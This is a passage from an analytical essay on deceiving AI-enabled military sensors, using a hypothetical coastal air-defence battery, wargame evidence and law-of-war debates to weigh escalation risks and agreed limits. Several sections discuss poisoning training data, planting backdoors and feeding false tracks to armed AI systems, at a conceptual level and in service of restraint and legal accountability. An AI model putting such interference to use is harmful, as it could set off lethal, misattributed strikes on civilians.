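Having the exploit also made teams more willing to attack in other ways. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on its nuclear command, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Only teams with the exploit used nuclear weapons. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, each group had fewer than 30, so the 21 per cent in the table is about six teams and the 11 per cent about three. The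 gap between those two groups could easily be luck. But if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have had it is below 1 in 500.

### What the vulnerable teams did

Teams with a vulnerability were in the position of a victim who knows about an intrusion but cannot fix it, the case that Gartzke and Lindsay found hardest to predict. They mostly became more careful. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. None of the written plans gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

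This is good evidence against the idea that frightened victims usually strike first. But no team's command system had stopped working, and a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might be less willing to wait.

Many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or even automating the launch. One team told some of its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, and planned to inform the neighbour. This is close to Schelling's black box, because the team deliberately gave up some control to frighten its opponent.

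A neighbour that attacked this team's nuclear command could therefore cause the launch it was trying to prevent. But nobody in the game had to face that danger. Half the teams decided whether to attack a command system and half decided how to protect one, but no team had a live opponent, and the organisers did not work out what would have happened after each plan.

Schneider and colleagues therefore provide the best experimental support for the view that states will attack anyway, but only when the attack is expected to stop the other side from firing, as the organisers told players the exploit probably would. A's interference might instead make B's battery fire. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit unusually powerful, and say that a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target state had centralised its nuclear command and had very few backups.

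Schneider (2026) has since argued that a network's structure determines how cyberattacks can affect it. Highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated and entangled ones make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. If B's radar also feeds a nuclear warning centre, A should worry more about inadvertent or accidental use.

Players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them bolder. But they still had to persuade their teammates, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders would feel far more pressure, but it is hard to say whether that would make them hold back or attack sooner.

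### When players don't know what the rival's AI can do

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, played "Green State" in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other played without knowing them.

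In the second round, Purple fired missiles at one of Green's allies and killed four Green military advisers. The players then had to choose a military response and say which part of Purple's military network it should affect: sensing, processing, communications, decision-making or weapons. Few other games have tested so directly whether players would attack an adversary's sensing.

In the first round, before the missile strike, the responses the two groups chose did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Players in both tended to combine diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect how risky a crisis seems, which favours the third view. But with only 14 or 15 people in each group, a large difference could have gone undetected. For example, if 9 of 14 players in one group and 5 of 15 in the other had chosen a given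 response, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The discussions suggest that uncertainty did matter. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do made more effort to contact Purple's government, and wanted each side to understand the other's capabilities better. That gives the first view some support, and suggests that uncertainty could make governments more careful before fighting starts. But CSIS also concludes that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting.

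Some players who knew about Purple's AI accepted a small version of A's gamble. They wanted to send more surveillance equipment to the region, although they realised that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this for deliberate escalation. They thought that diplomats could explain what Green was doing, and that the software would rarely predict a war because wars are rare. This may be true of software that learns from past crises, but an air-defence battery can fire without predicting a war.

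CSIS warns states not to blind an adversary so thoroughly that they trigger a "dead hand", an automated system for launching nuclear weapons. In its own games, however, the organisers decided all of Purple's moves in advance. Players could worry about how Purple's machines would react to an attack on its sensors, but choosing whether to attack could not change what Purple did.

### Machines that misread a crisis

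*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame between China and the United States and its allies, including Japan. Both sides relied heavily on AI and autonomous weapons. On the American and Japanese side, people made most decisions, but the forces sent into danger were mainly uncrewed. China let AI make many battlefield decisions, though most of its forces were crewed.

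In the wargame described in a Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States then launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend much on AI.

This is one of the few cases in which players attacked an adversary's military AI, and they did so very early in the crisis, which favours the second view. The carrier did not react dangerously, but the Americans had only cut off its source of advice, not fed false information to an armed machine. The limited damage also fits Schneider's argument that a force is a less tempting target if it can still fight without its digital systems.

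The US and Japanese players then held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences in fully automatic mode. According to RAND, they used this mode to signal resolve. The Chinese players watched the exercise but took no action. Perhaps the automatic defences discouraged them, but they may have had no reason to attack an exercise.

China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used AI and drones to stop civilian ships from leaving Japanese ports, which led to the sinking of an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt Chinese submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at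 the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, when machines decide quickly, people have little time to stop a move that the other side will misunderstand. China may have considered its attacks low-risk because nobody was aboard the cargo ship or the aircraft, but the attacks contributed to the sinking of the submarine. China then felt it had to retaliate because its sailors had died.

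Speed was probably only part of the reason. The Americans were confused by what China's AI was trying to achieve, and would have been even if it had taken a day to choose that port. Because people made the allies' decisions, the allies were less likely to escalate by mistake, but they also let China take the initiative. A government that thought caution would lose it the initiative might give its machines more control.

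The RAND game counts against the view that the escalation risk is overrated, because attacks on uncrewed machines led to deaths in the game. It was a single game, though, and different players might have ignored the cargo ship. It also provides little evidence on whether uncertainty about the reaction would deter an attacker. The AI's decisions surprised the Americans, but these surprises did not come from their attack on the carrier.

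### Players who distrusted their own AI

If A deceives B's sensors, much depends on whether B's leaders believe what the sensors report. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues studied this question in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. The US State Department sponsored the study, and the participants included senior American officials and AI researchers.

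In the tabletop exercise, participants advised a national leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. AI's role grew over the rounds. At first, participants decided whether to add it to nuclear command. Later, it combined data from many sources, advised leaders and helped to choose targets. One round dealt with attacks on the AI that advised leaders.

Participants gave less weight to information from AI than to information from people. Some said officials know roughly how far to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people may also overestimate intelligence from human sources. Participants worried a great deal about poisoned data, especially if leaders relied on a single system that combined many sources. If they suspected tampering, some wanted to go back to the last data they trusted, though they were unsure this was technically possible.

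If A creates false bombers on B's radar, sceptical leaders may ask for other evidence before they retaliate, as the third view would predict. But Wehsener and colleagues point out that leaders might also trust the system when it is wrong, or distrust it when it is right and so doubt a warning of real bombers. An attacker could benefit from the doubt alone, because leaders who don't know what to believe may be unable to decide.

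Participants were still willing to leave the AI switched on during the crisis, and some wanted to use that time to test its accuracy without relying on it. That is sensible for software that only gives advice, but a battery in automatic mode can fire without anyone first judging whether the software is right.

One former senior US official in the study thought that "uncertainty decreases stability", which is almost the opposite of the first view. The exercise did not test this, because participants were advisers and possible victims, and nobody had to decide whether to attack a system whose reaction was unknown. The report does not say how many people played, and they did not face different versions of the crisis that would allow a comparison. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, which calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk, notes that this exercise was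 not specifically experimental.

### Games since 2024

Recent games have more often cast AI as a government than as a sensor under attack. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one run by AI and one by people, in a crisis over Taiwan. The China team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan when it faced the AI, but backed down when it faced the people.

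The institute suggests that the AI had signalled a preference for minimising confrontation, while the human council seemed more willing to act aggressively. This fits Schelling's argument that the risk of a violent response can deter. But the human council deterred China by looking willing to fight rather than by being unpredictable, and the institute says other factors may have contributed.

William & Mary's *Ba's Maze After Action Report* describes a university wargame that included a Chinese cyberattack on American surveillance satellites. The US team raised its military alert level and sent submarines to ping Chinese ones with sonar, and the Chinese players pinged back. The Americans clearly treated the loss of surveillance as more than a minor offence, but US special forces had already killed Chinese advisers in the first move. The organisers had written the cyberattack into the scenario,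 so the game does not show whether the Chinese players would have chosen it.

Other organisers have used AI to make an opponent less predictable. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The organisers gave the AI priorities and limits but no script, and it made new decisions every turn. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. In both games, however, the AI played a government, and the players were not trying to deceive its sensors.

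No published game appears to have had players choose whether to interfere with an armed machine's sensing without knowing how it would react, and then face the reaction. That condition matters most for judging whether states would take the escalation risk.

### A game that would test it

A better game could use the coastal battery. One room of players would act as A's government and another as B's. The battery would be a simulation running real tracking and classification software, trained by engineers who took no further part in the game. A's players would receive an intelligence file and could jam the radar, send it false aircraft, bomb the battery or wait. Before acting, they would write down what they expected the battery to do.

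The software would then run without a scripted result. B's players would see only what their sensors and officers reported, and would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether anyone had interfered. The game would continue, so A's players would have to deal with the consequences.

To find out whether uncertainty about the risk deters people, the organisers would need to separate that uncertainty from the risk itself. They could run thousands of trials in advance and choose a battery that fires at the wrong target in about 15 per cent of attacks. They would tell one group of A's teams this figure. A second group would face the same battery but learn only that the figure was between 1 and 30 per cent. To check that players cared about the risk at all, a third group would face a safer battery and learn that its figure was 1 per cent.

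If the second group attacked much less often than the first, that would be strong evidence that uncertainty itself restrains people. If both attacked equally often, only the size of the risk would seem to matter. The reactions of B's players would test the third view, especially if the battery had just shot down an airliner.

Suppose 82 per cent of the teams that knew the risk attacked, the same share as in Schneider's second scenario, but only 50 per cent of the teams that knew just the range of the risk did. The organisers would need about 35 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Three groups of that size would require slightly fewer teams than Schneider and colleagues recruited, though each game would also need players for B. If uncertainty reduced the share only to 70 per cent, the organisers would need about 200 teams in each group.

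Language models could play a wargame to help organisers find faults in the rules, but they could not show whether people would hold back. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis because it was still unclear how similarly the two behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis played by AI, and its full title includes the answer "We Don't Know".

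A cheaper version could keep the human players and replace the real software with hidden rules. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics to include autonomous vehicles and AI that helps crews understand the battlefield. Organisers could write the battery's mistakes into similar rules that the players don't see, but the battery could then make only the mistakes the organisers had thought of.

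The players should include air operations planners, hackers, diplomats and former ministers, from the United States and other countries. Each team should play several times, because a team that has interfered safely three times may stop worrying about the fourth attempt. Some teams should have orders to provoke the battery into firing first, since they might welcome the uncertainty that makes other teams hold back.

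## Legal responsibility and agreed limits

Wargame players don't face trial or complaints from treaty partners if they provoke a battery into firing. Real planners might hold back, even when interfering looked worthwhile, if they expected to be held responsible for the shot or had promised not to interfere with the battery.

### Who answers for the shot?

Suppose A and B are already at war, and A's false signals make an airliner look like a bomber to B's battery, which fires at it. B launched the missile, but A caused the mistake, so each government can say that the other killed the passengers.

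In the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary, and whoever carries one out takes on most of the duties that protect civilians. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks when those duties pass from the owner of a deceived weapon to the person who deceived it. A sticker or a corrupted data file hurts nobody by itself. Kwik, a researcher in international law, therefore looks at the violence that follows, and at whether the deceiver intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Applied to the coastal battery, his framework gives these answers:

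| What A wants | Example | Is A's interference an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| To harm B's forces | The battery shoots down one of B's own aircraft | Yes |
| To harm civilians | The battery shoots down an airliner | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| To waste B's missiles, whatever they hit | The battery fires at false tracks | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| To make the battery unreliable in any way | B loses faith in it and switches it off | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
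| To get past unseen | The battery ignores A's aircraft | Usually not |

If the interference is an attack, A must check that whatever the battery will hit is a lawful target. It must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until no airliner is in range. It must also call off the operation if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the interference is only a countermeasure, A still owes civilians "constant care" and may not set off an obvious massacre, but it doesn't have to weigh civilian deaths against the military advantage.

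This would matter to the commander in the earlier example, who could discount the risk to an airliner's passengers because B would have fired the missile. If the shot was foreseeable, he would have to treat that risk as if he had fired the missile himself.

In every case, B must still monitor the battery, step in if the weapon endangers civilians, and protect it against the kinds of interference that B can reasonably foresee and identify.

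Neither Kwik's framework, which is a proposal, nor the Oslo Manual of 2020, which gives a group of experts' view of the law, binds anyone. Under the manual, a hacker is responsible if they choose a weapon's targets or intend it to strike indiscriminately. If the hacker merely foresees indiscriminate fire, the manual seems to leave the attacker's duties with the owner. Kwik would transfer them to the hacker, because even a careful owner may not notice the deception until the weapon fires. That is a good reason, since civilians are safer if the duties fall on someone who knows that the weapon is about to go wrong.

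Flying past unseen may not stay in the bottom row. If A's jamming also blocks an airliner's coded reply, the battery might fire at the airliner, and A might have been able to foresee that. The framework also doesn't cover a provocateur who wants B to shoot at one of A's own empty drones, because it considers only harm to B's forces and to civilians.

### Can an attacker plead ignorance?

A rule based on foresight seems to favour attackers who know very little, because the less they can predict, the less likely they are to owe an attacker's duties. Suppose A's specialists can say only that the chance of a wrongful shot is between 1 and 30 per cent. Kwik gives no percentage at which harm becomes foreseeable, and he accepts that people who merely degrade a weapon's accuracy often can't predict the consequences.

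But A doesn't need to know exactly what the battery will hit. Kwik thinks it doesn't matter whether an attacker can predict how the errors will divide between soldiers and civilians, as long as it can foresee harm to either. A would therefore struggle to plead ignorance if it created false bombers beside a busy air route, but it would have a better case if it created them over empty sea.

Uncertainty about the effects of its interference helped A to avoid the duties that apply to attacks, but once the interference counts as an attack, that uncertainty makes those duties harder to fulfil. The law forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. If A can't tell whether the battery will fire at a decoy or at a passenger jet, it may have to cancel the operation.

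A cynical air force might decide not to rehearse its interference so that it could claim to be surprised by a wrongful shot. If it rehearsed 300 times and saw two wrongful shots, its records would show that it knew of the danger. The duty to verify targets applies to people who are planning an attack, so it doesn't clearly oblige A to find out whether it is planning one. A court could close this gap by asking what a reasonable planner would have tested, which Kwik's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" allows.

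Timing creates a similar gap. Kwik thinks poisoning training data is less likely than other methods to count as an attack, because the attacker can't know when or where the owner will use the weapon. A backdoor, which makes a poisoned system misbehave only when it encounters a chosen trigger, is the most likely to count, because the attacker controls the moment and the result. Attackers would thus be under stricter rules for failures they can control than for random ones that may come much later. The Army lawyer Aaron Conti's plan to poison rivals' data in peacetime could face fewer legal limits as a result.

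In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik admits that his method may not work for some weapons. He gives the example of an intruder sending false messages to drones in a swarm that has no central controller. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, so both sides may be unable to predict the outcome even if they try. He concedes that this makes it harder to determine who bears the main responsibility under his framework. The law therefore gives attackers the least guidance on these weapons, which should worry them most.

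The law may also treat fooling a machine differently from fooling a person. Perfidy means pretending to have protected status, for example as a civilian, in order to betray the enemy's trust. If A makes the battery label its bombers "airliner" and then bombs the coast, that looks like perfidy. Kwik leans towards the view that only humans can be deceived in the legal sense, because a machine executes its programming. On that view, the trick is more likely to be unlawful if one of B's officers approves each shot than if the battery is in automatic mode. Civilians would suffer in both cases, because B would have reason to distrust the next real airliner.

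Proving what A knew would be difficult. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique, since someone who installs a precise backdoor almost certainly wanted that precise result. But B is probably the only party able to examine the battery, and A would call B's findings propaganda. Kwik replies that his framework is meant mainly for people who want to obey the law but don't know what their duties are. Armed forces do employ lawyers to advise such people. The framework would do much less to restrain a government that expects to stay hidden.

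The earlier model shows how much secrecy weakens a penalty. In the crisis, a penalty that followed every violent reaction had to exceed about 113 to make A wait. If A thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will prove its role, the penalty has to exceed about 450, which is more than twice the loss of 200 that A already expected from the reaction itself.

### When the defender becomes the attacker

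In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, considers who the attacker is if A interferes with a missile that B has already launched. If A takes complete control of the missile and uses it to damage B, he sees a strong argument that A has become the attacker. If A merely deflects it without choosing a new target, B probably remains the attacker, since B committed the act of violence. He expects many cases to fall between these extremes and be hard to classify.

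Boothby has elsewhere called a deflection of this kind a "parry". He mainly asks whether the defender wants to use the missile as a weapon, while Kwik asks what the defender knows. Suppose a missile is heading for A's base, and A can jam it only over a city, where A realises it will probably fall. A doesn't want to hit the city, so this looks like a parry. On Kwik's approach, A may still have to take precautions as an attacker, and that could decide whether A is allowed to save its base.

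Estonian officials suspected that Russian jamming had diverted the Ukrainian drone that crashed in Estonia in 2025. If so, the jamming was probably a parry as far as Ukraine and Russia were concerned, but Estonia wasn't fighting either of them. Boothby asks whether the state that launches a deflected missile, the state that deflects it, or both would breach the UN Charter if the missile killed people in a third country, and leaves the question open. He also asks who the criminal would be if one side's automated defence interfered with the other side's AI weapon and caused it to attack civilians. In that case, perhaps nobody would have made a decision that a court could easily judge.

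### A drone tricked into firing first

The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict has begun. In the coastal crisis, where nobody has fired, the main question is whether either side may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. According to Boothby, stopping a rival from using AI-enabled force against a state is not in itself a use of force, provided the state's action is not forceful and does not affect other countries. A could therefore claim that harmless jamming does not breach the Charter. The claim would be much weaker if the jamming were meant to clear the way for A's bombers.

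Many lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The phrase comes from an American complaint about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Leys uses the example of the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, to show how a deceiver could exploit this right.

A pilot who detects that a missile's radar has locked on may fire first, because the law may treat the attack as already under way. If Hamas put a targeting radar on the roof of a school, a Harpy drone might react to the same kind of signal, but it would destroy its own recordings when it dived into the radar. The International Court of Justice puts the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence, so Israel would have to explain the ruined school without the data that triggered the strike.

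Leys proposes an "orange box" rule, named after the colour of aircraft flight recorders. Before a weapon fires in anticipation of an attack, it should transmit the data behind its decision to a friendly system. The data could prove that there was a radar on the roof, but it might also prove that there was no missile. Leys finds little support in international law for a right of *mistaken* self-defence, however reasonable the mistake, so proof that there was no missile would hurt Israel's case even though it had been tricked.

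Israel and Hamas are an awkward example because they have fought repeatedly, while Leys is mainly concerned with crises between states still at peace. The trick would matter more between two such states, A and B. If A switched on a targeting radar near the border and one of B's drones destroyed it, A could present itself as the victim and claim a right to hit back.

A might not have a right of self-defence. The Court has held that sending armed bands into another country can amount to an "armed attack", which permits self-defence, but that supplying weapons to fighters there does not. Leys thinks it is unclear which rule applies to a weapon that fires without a direct human order. For minor cases, he suggests following the claims commission for the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which held in 2005 that small border clashes between infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers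 died. B would then be responsible for the damage, but A could not lawfully go to war over it.

If governments accepted this rule, a state would gain less by provoking a first shot, because it would lose its legal excuse for war. But they might not accept it. Leys expects scepticism, and the rule could tempt a state to deploy dangerous weapons and call every shot an accident. A government whose pilots had died would probably care more about the deaths than about whether an officer had ordered the shot.

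### Absorbing the first blow

Leys also suggests raising the threshold at which some weapons return fire. In a crisis, a swarm of autonomous drones could fire back only after an actual attack. Suppose the swarm is patrolling a disputed border when a missile radar locks onto it, and its software calculates that a missile would destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the drones. Under his rule, the swarm could take evasive action but could not shoot until a missile had exploded.

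The owner would lose a few cheap machines but gain much better evidence than a prediction. A deceiver could no longer make the swarm fire with a radar signal alone. The deceiver would have to launch a real attack, which would make it the side that struck first.

Leys makes an exception when the incoming attack threatens human life. This is hard to dispute, but it probably exempts B's battery, which exists to protect people from missiles that arrive within moments. A could also exploit the exception by faking attacks that threaten people. A false missile heading for a barracks might still make the defences fire, while one heading for an empty drone should not.

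CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes a broader version, in which every country's autonomous systems would fire only if fired on first. A government could announce this policy without waiting for a treaty, and the arrangement could be stable as long as every country wants to avoid a clash. But A would also learn that it could jam such weapons at close range without being shot at.

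### Keeping out of nuclear command

Agreements could go further and put some targets off-limits, most obviously nuclear command and early-warning systems. Nuclear-armed states would promise not to break into these systems, plant software in them or interfere with the data they produce.

In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, Washington and Moscow each undertook to tell the other immediately about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. This commitment didn't forbid interference, but it gave the two governments a reason to talk before they assumed the worst.

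A ban on intrusion would be much harder to enforce than a limit on missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not an exploit on a laptop. A would find it hard to prove that it had stayed out of B's command network. B could invite inspectors to search the network, but they would learn how to break into it. If B's own technicians found foreign software, they would still have to work out who had put it there.

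Spying makes it harder to decide what an agreement should prohibit. A state may want to spy on a rival's command system for warning of an attack, so a ban on all intrusion would deprive it of useful intelligence. A ban on sabotage alone would be easier to accept but less reassuring, since a victim often can't tell a spy from a saboteur. The broader ban is better because any discovered intrusion would be a clear breach, whatever its purpose, which might make officials more hesitant to approve one.

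The parties would also have to agree on which systems the ban covered. A complete list would show an attacker which targets were most important. Without a list, A couldn't know that B's coastal radar sent its tracks to the nuclear warning centre and was therefore protected. B might also connect more of its ordinary radars to the centre to put them off-limits, which would increase the entanglement that makes these attacks dangerous.

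Some governments would refuse the ban because it would require them to give up one of the attacks they value most. A state that hopes to limit the damage of a nuclear war may want to keep its options for disabling the other side's missiles.

### Restraint towards risky AI systems

Hoffman and Kim ask for restraint in any operation that targets or uses AI and carries significant escalation risks. This restraint could protect systems outside nuclear command, such as software that leaders use to determine whether an attack has begun.

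Deciding which risks are significant is the hard part. If each government decides for itself, the commitment will restrain the cautious ones most. A's planners could conclude that B's battery is a minor target because B could still retaliate without it. B's planners might disagree if fifty other batteries ran the same software.

It is also difficult to write a ban on interfering with "AI systems" that excludes ordinary electronic warfare. A jammer that raises the noise in an old radar does the same to a radar with a neural network behind it, and A may not know which kind it faces. The ban could be read so narrowly that it covers almost nothing, because A would say that it had only jammed a radar, or so broadly that it covers almost all jamming. No air force is likely to accept the broad reading, since jamming keeps its pilots alive. It would also be unreasonable to stop a country from jamming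 drones that are about to hit its cities.

A narrower rule could deal with the time, place and effect of the interference. The US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in 1989, is a precedent. In peacetime, the two countries' armed forces were to avoid interfering with each other's command-and-control networks in ways that could hurt personnel or damage equipment. The wording didn't distinguish between electronic warfare and hacking, or between simple and sophisticated targets.

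An updated version could forbid states at peace from feeding false tracks to armed air defences, and from jamming those defences near civilian air routes. Military jamming exercises could continue elsewhere. A would still have to predict when other interference "could" hurt someone, which it finds difficult, but an outright ban on false tracks would remove the need for that judgment for the most dangerous method. B could catch some violations because neighbouring receivers might detect strong jamming. Hidden changes to the battery's software would be as hard to detect as before, and B could mistake the results for a malfunction.

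### An incidents agreement for machines

The most popular model for limits of this kind is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, sometimes colliding. The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and set up regular meetings between the two navies. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other and from shining searchlights on each other's bridges. The searchlight rule protected human eyes rather than automated sensors, but it shows that rivals can agree not to blind each other when they meet in peacetime.

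CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would agree on how their systems should behave when those systems meet. They could also tell each other where they planned to deploy them, consult when something went wrong and perhaps set up a hotline. A related proposal would mark autonomous weapons with lights, paint or radio signals, and another would keep them away from places such as airliner routes.

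The advantage of rules about behaviour is that each side can check whether the other follows them. B won't show A the code of its patrol drones, but A can see whether they keep their distance or lock their radars on A's ships. Such rules are good at constraining the drones but poor at constraining an attacker who interferes with them. Even if an incidents agreement required B's drones to hold fire, A could secretly tamper with their sensing and wait for them to break the rules. The agreement would need a separate clause against interference, which would be the hardest one to verify.

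Governments also abandon rules that put their forces at a serious disadvantage. CNAS gives the example of prize law, which regulated attacks on merchant ships. In the First World War, it required submarines to surface, which made them easy to destroy, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against jamming would face the same pressure once A's pilots started to die. A is most likely to obey the rule before the first shot, when it loses little by doing so.

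Agreements of this type have had mixed results in Asia. China and the United States made deals on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. China and India fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite earlier agreements, but both armies mostly avoided using firearms, as those agreements required, and CNAS thinks this probably saved lives. An incidents agreement could similarly discourage the most dangerous tests of B's battery, even if it failed to stop A from testing it altogether.

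Some Chinese officers have shown interest. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for measures to build trust with the United States, including on military AI, and pointed to the 1972 agreement as an example. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests building on the two countries' existing talks about maritime incidents. This would be easier than starting new talks, because the officers involved already know how to discuss a near miss.

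### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to change much. CNAS had pointed out in 2021 that a state would presumably sign such a commitment only if it already made launch decisions that way, so cheating would do relatively little harm to the other side. The statement was still useful because it showed the two governments could agree on something about military AI.

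The statement does not protect the information that reaches the humans who control the launch decision. A leader could keep full control of that decision while looking at false bombers on a screen. The statement also does not cover conventional weapons, including air-defence batteries in automatic mode. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which has started to create shared norms but does not put any particular sensor off-limits.

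The two governments came closer to addressing the problem in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. At the start of October, the next exchange had not yet taken place and had a November deadline.

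Setting up a communication channel doesn't bar either state from attacking the other's sensors, and the channel is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

If A and B had such a channel when the battery fired, B would ask whether A had interfered, and A would deny it even if it had. But B could also say that nobody had ordered the shot and that it had taken its other batteries out of automatic mode. A could check the second claim by watching those batteries. Leaders who want to avoid a war sometimes welcome the explanation that nobody ordered a shot. When Iran shot down the American drone in 2019, Trump suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake.
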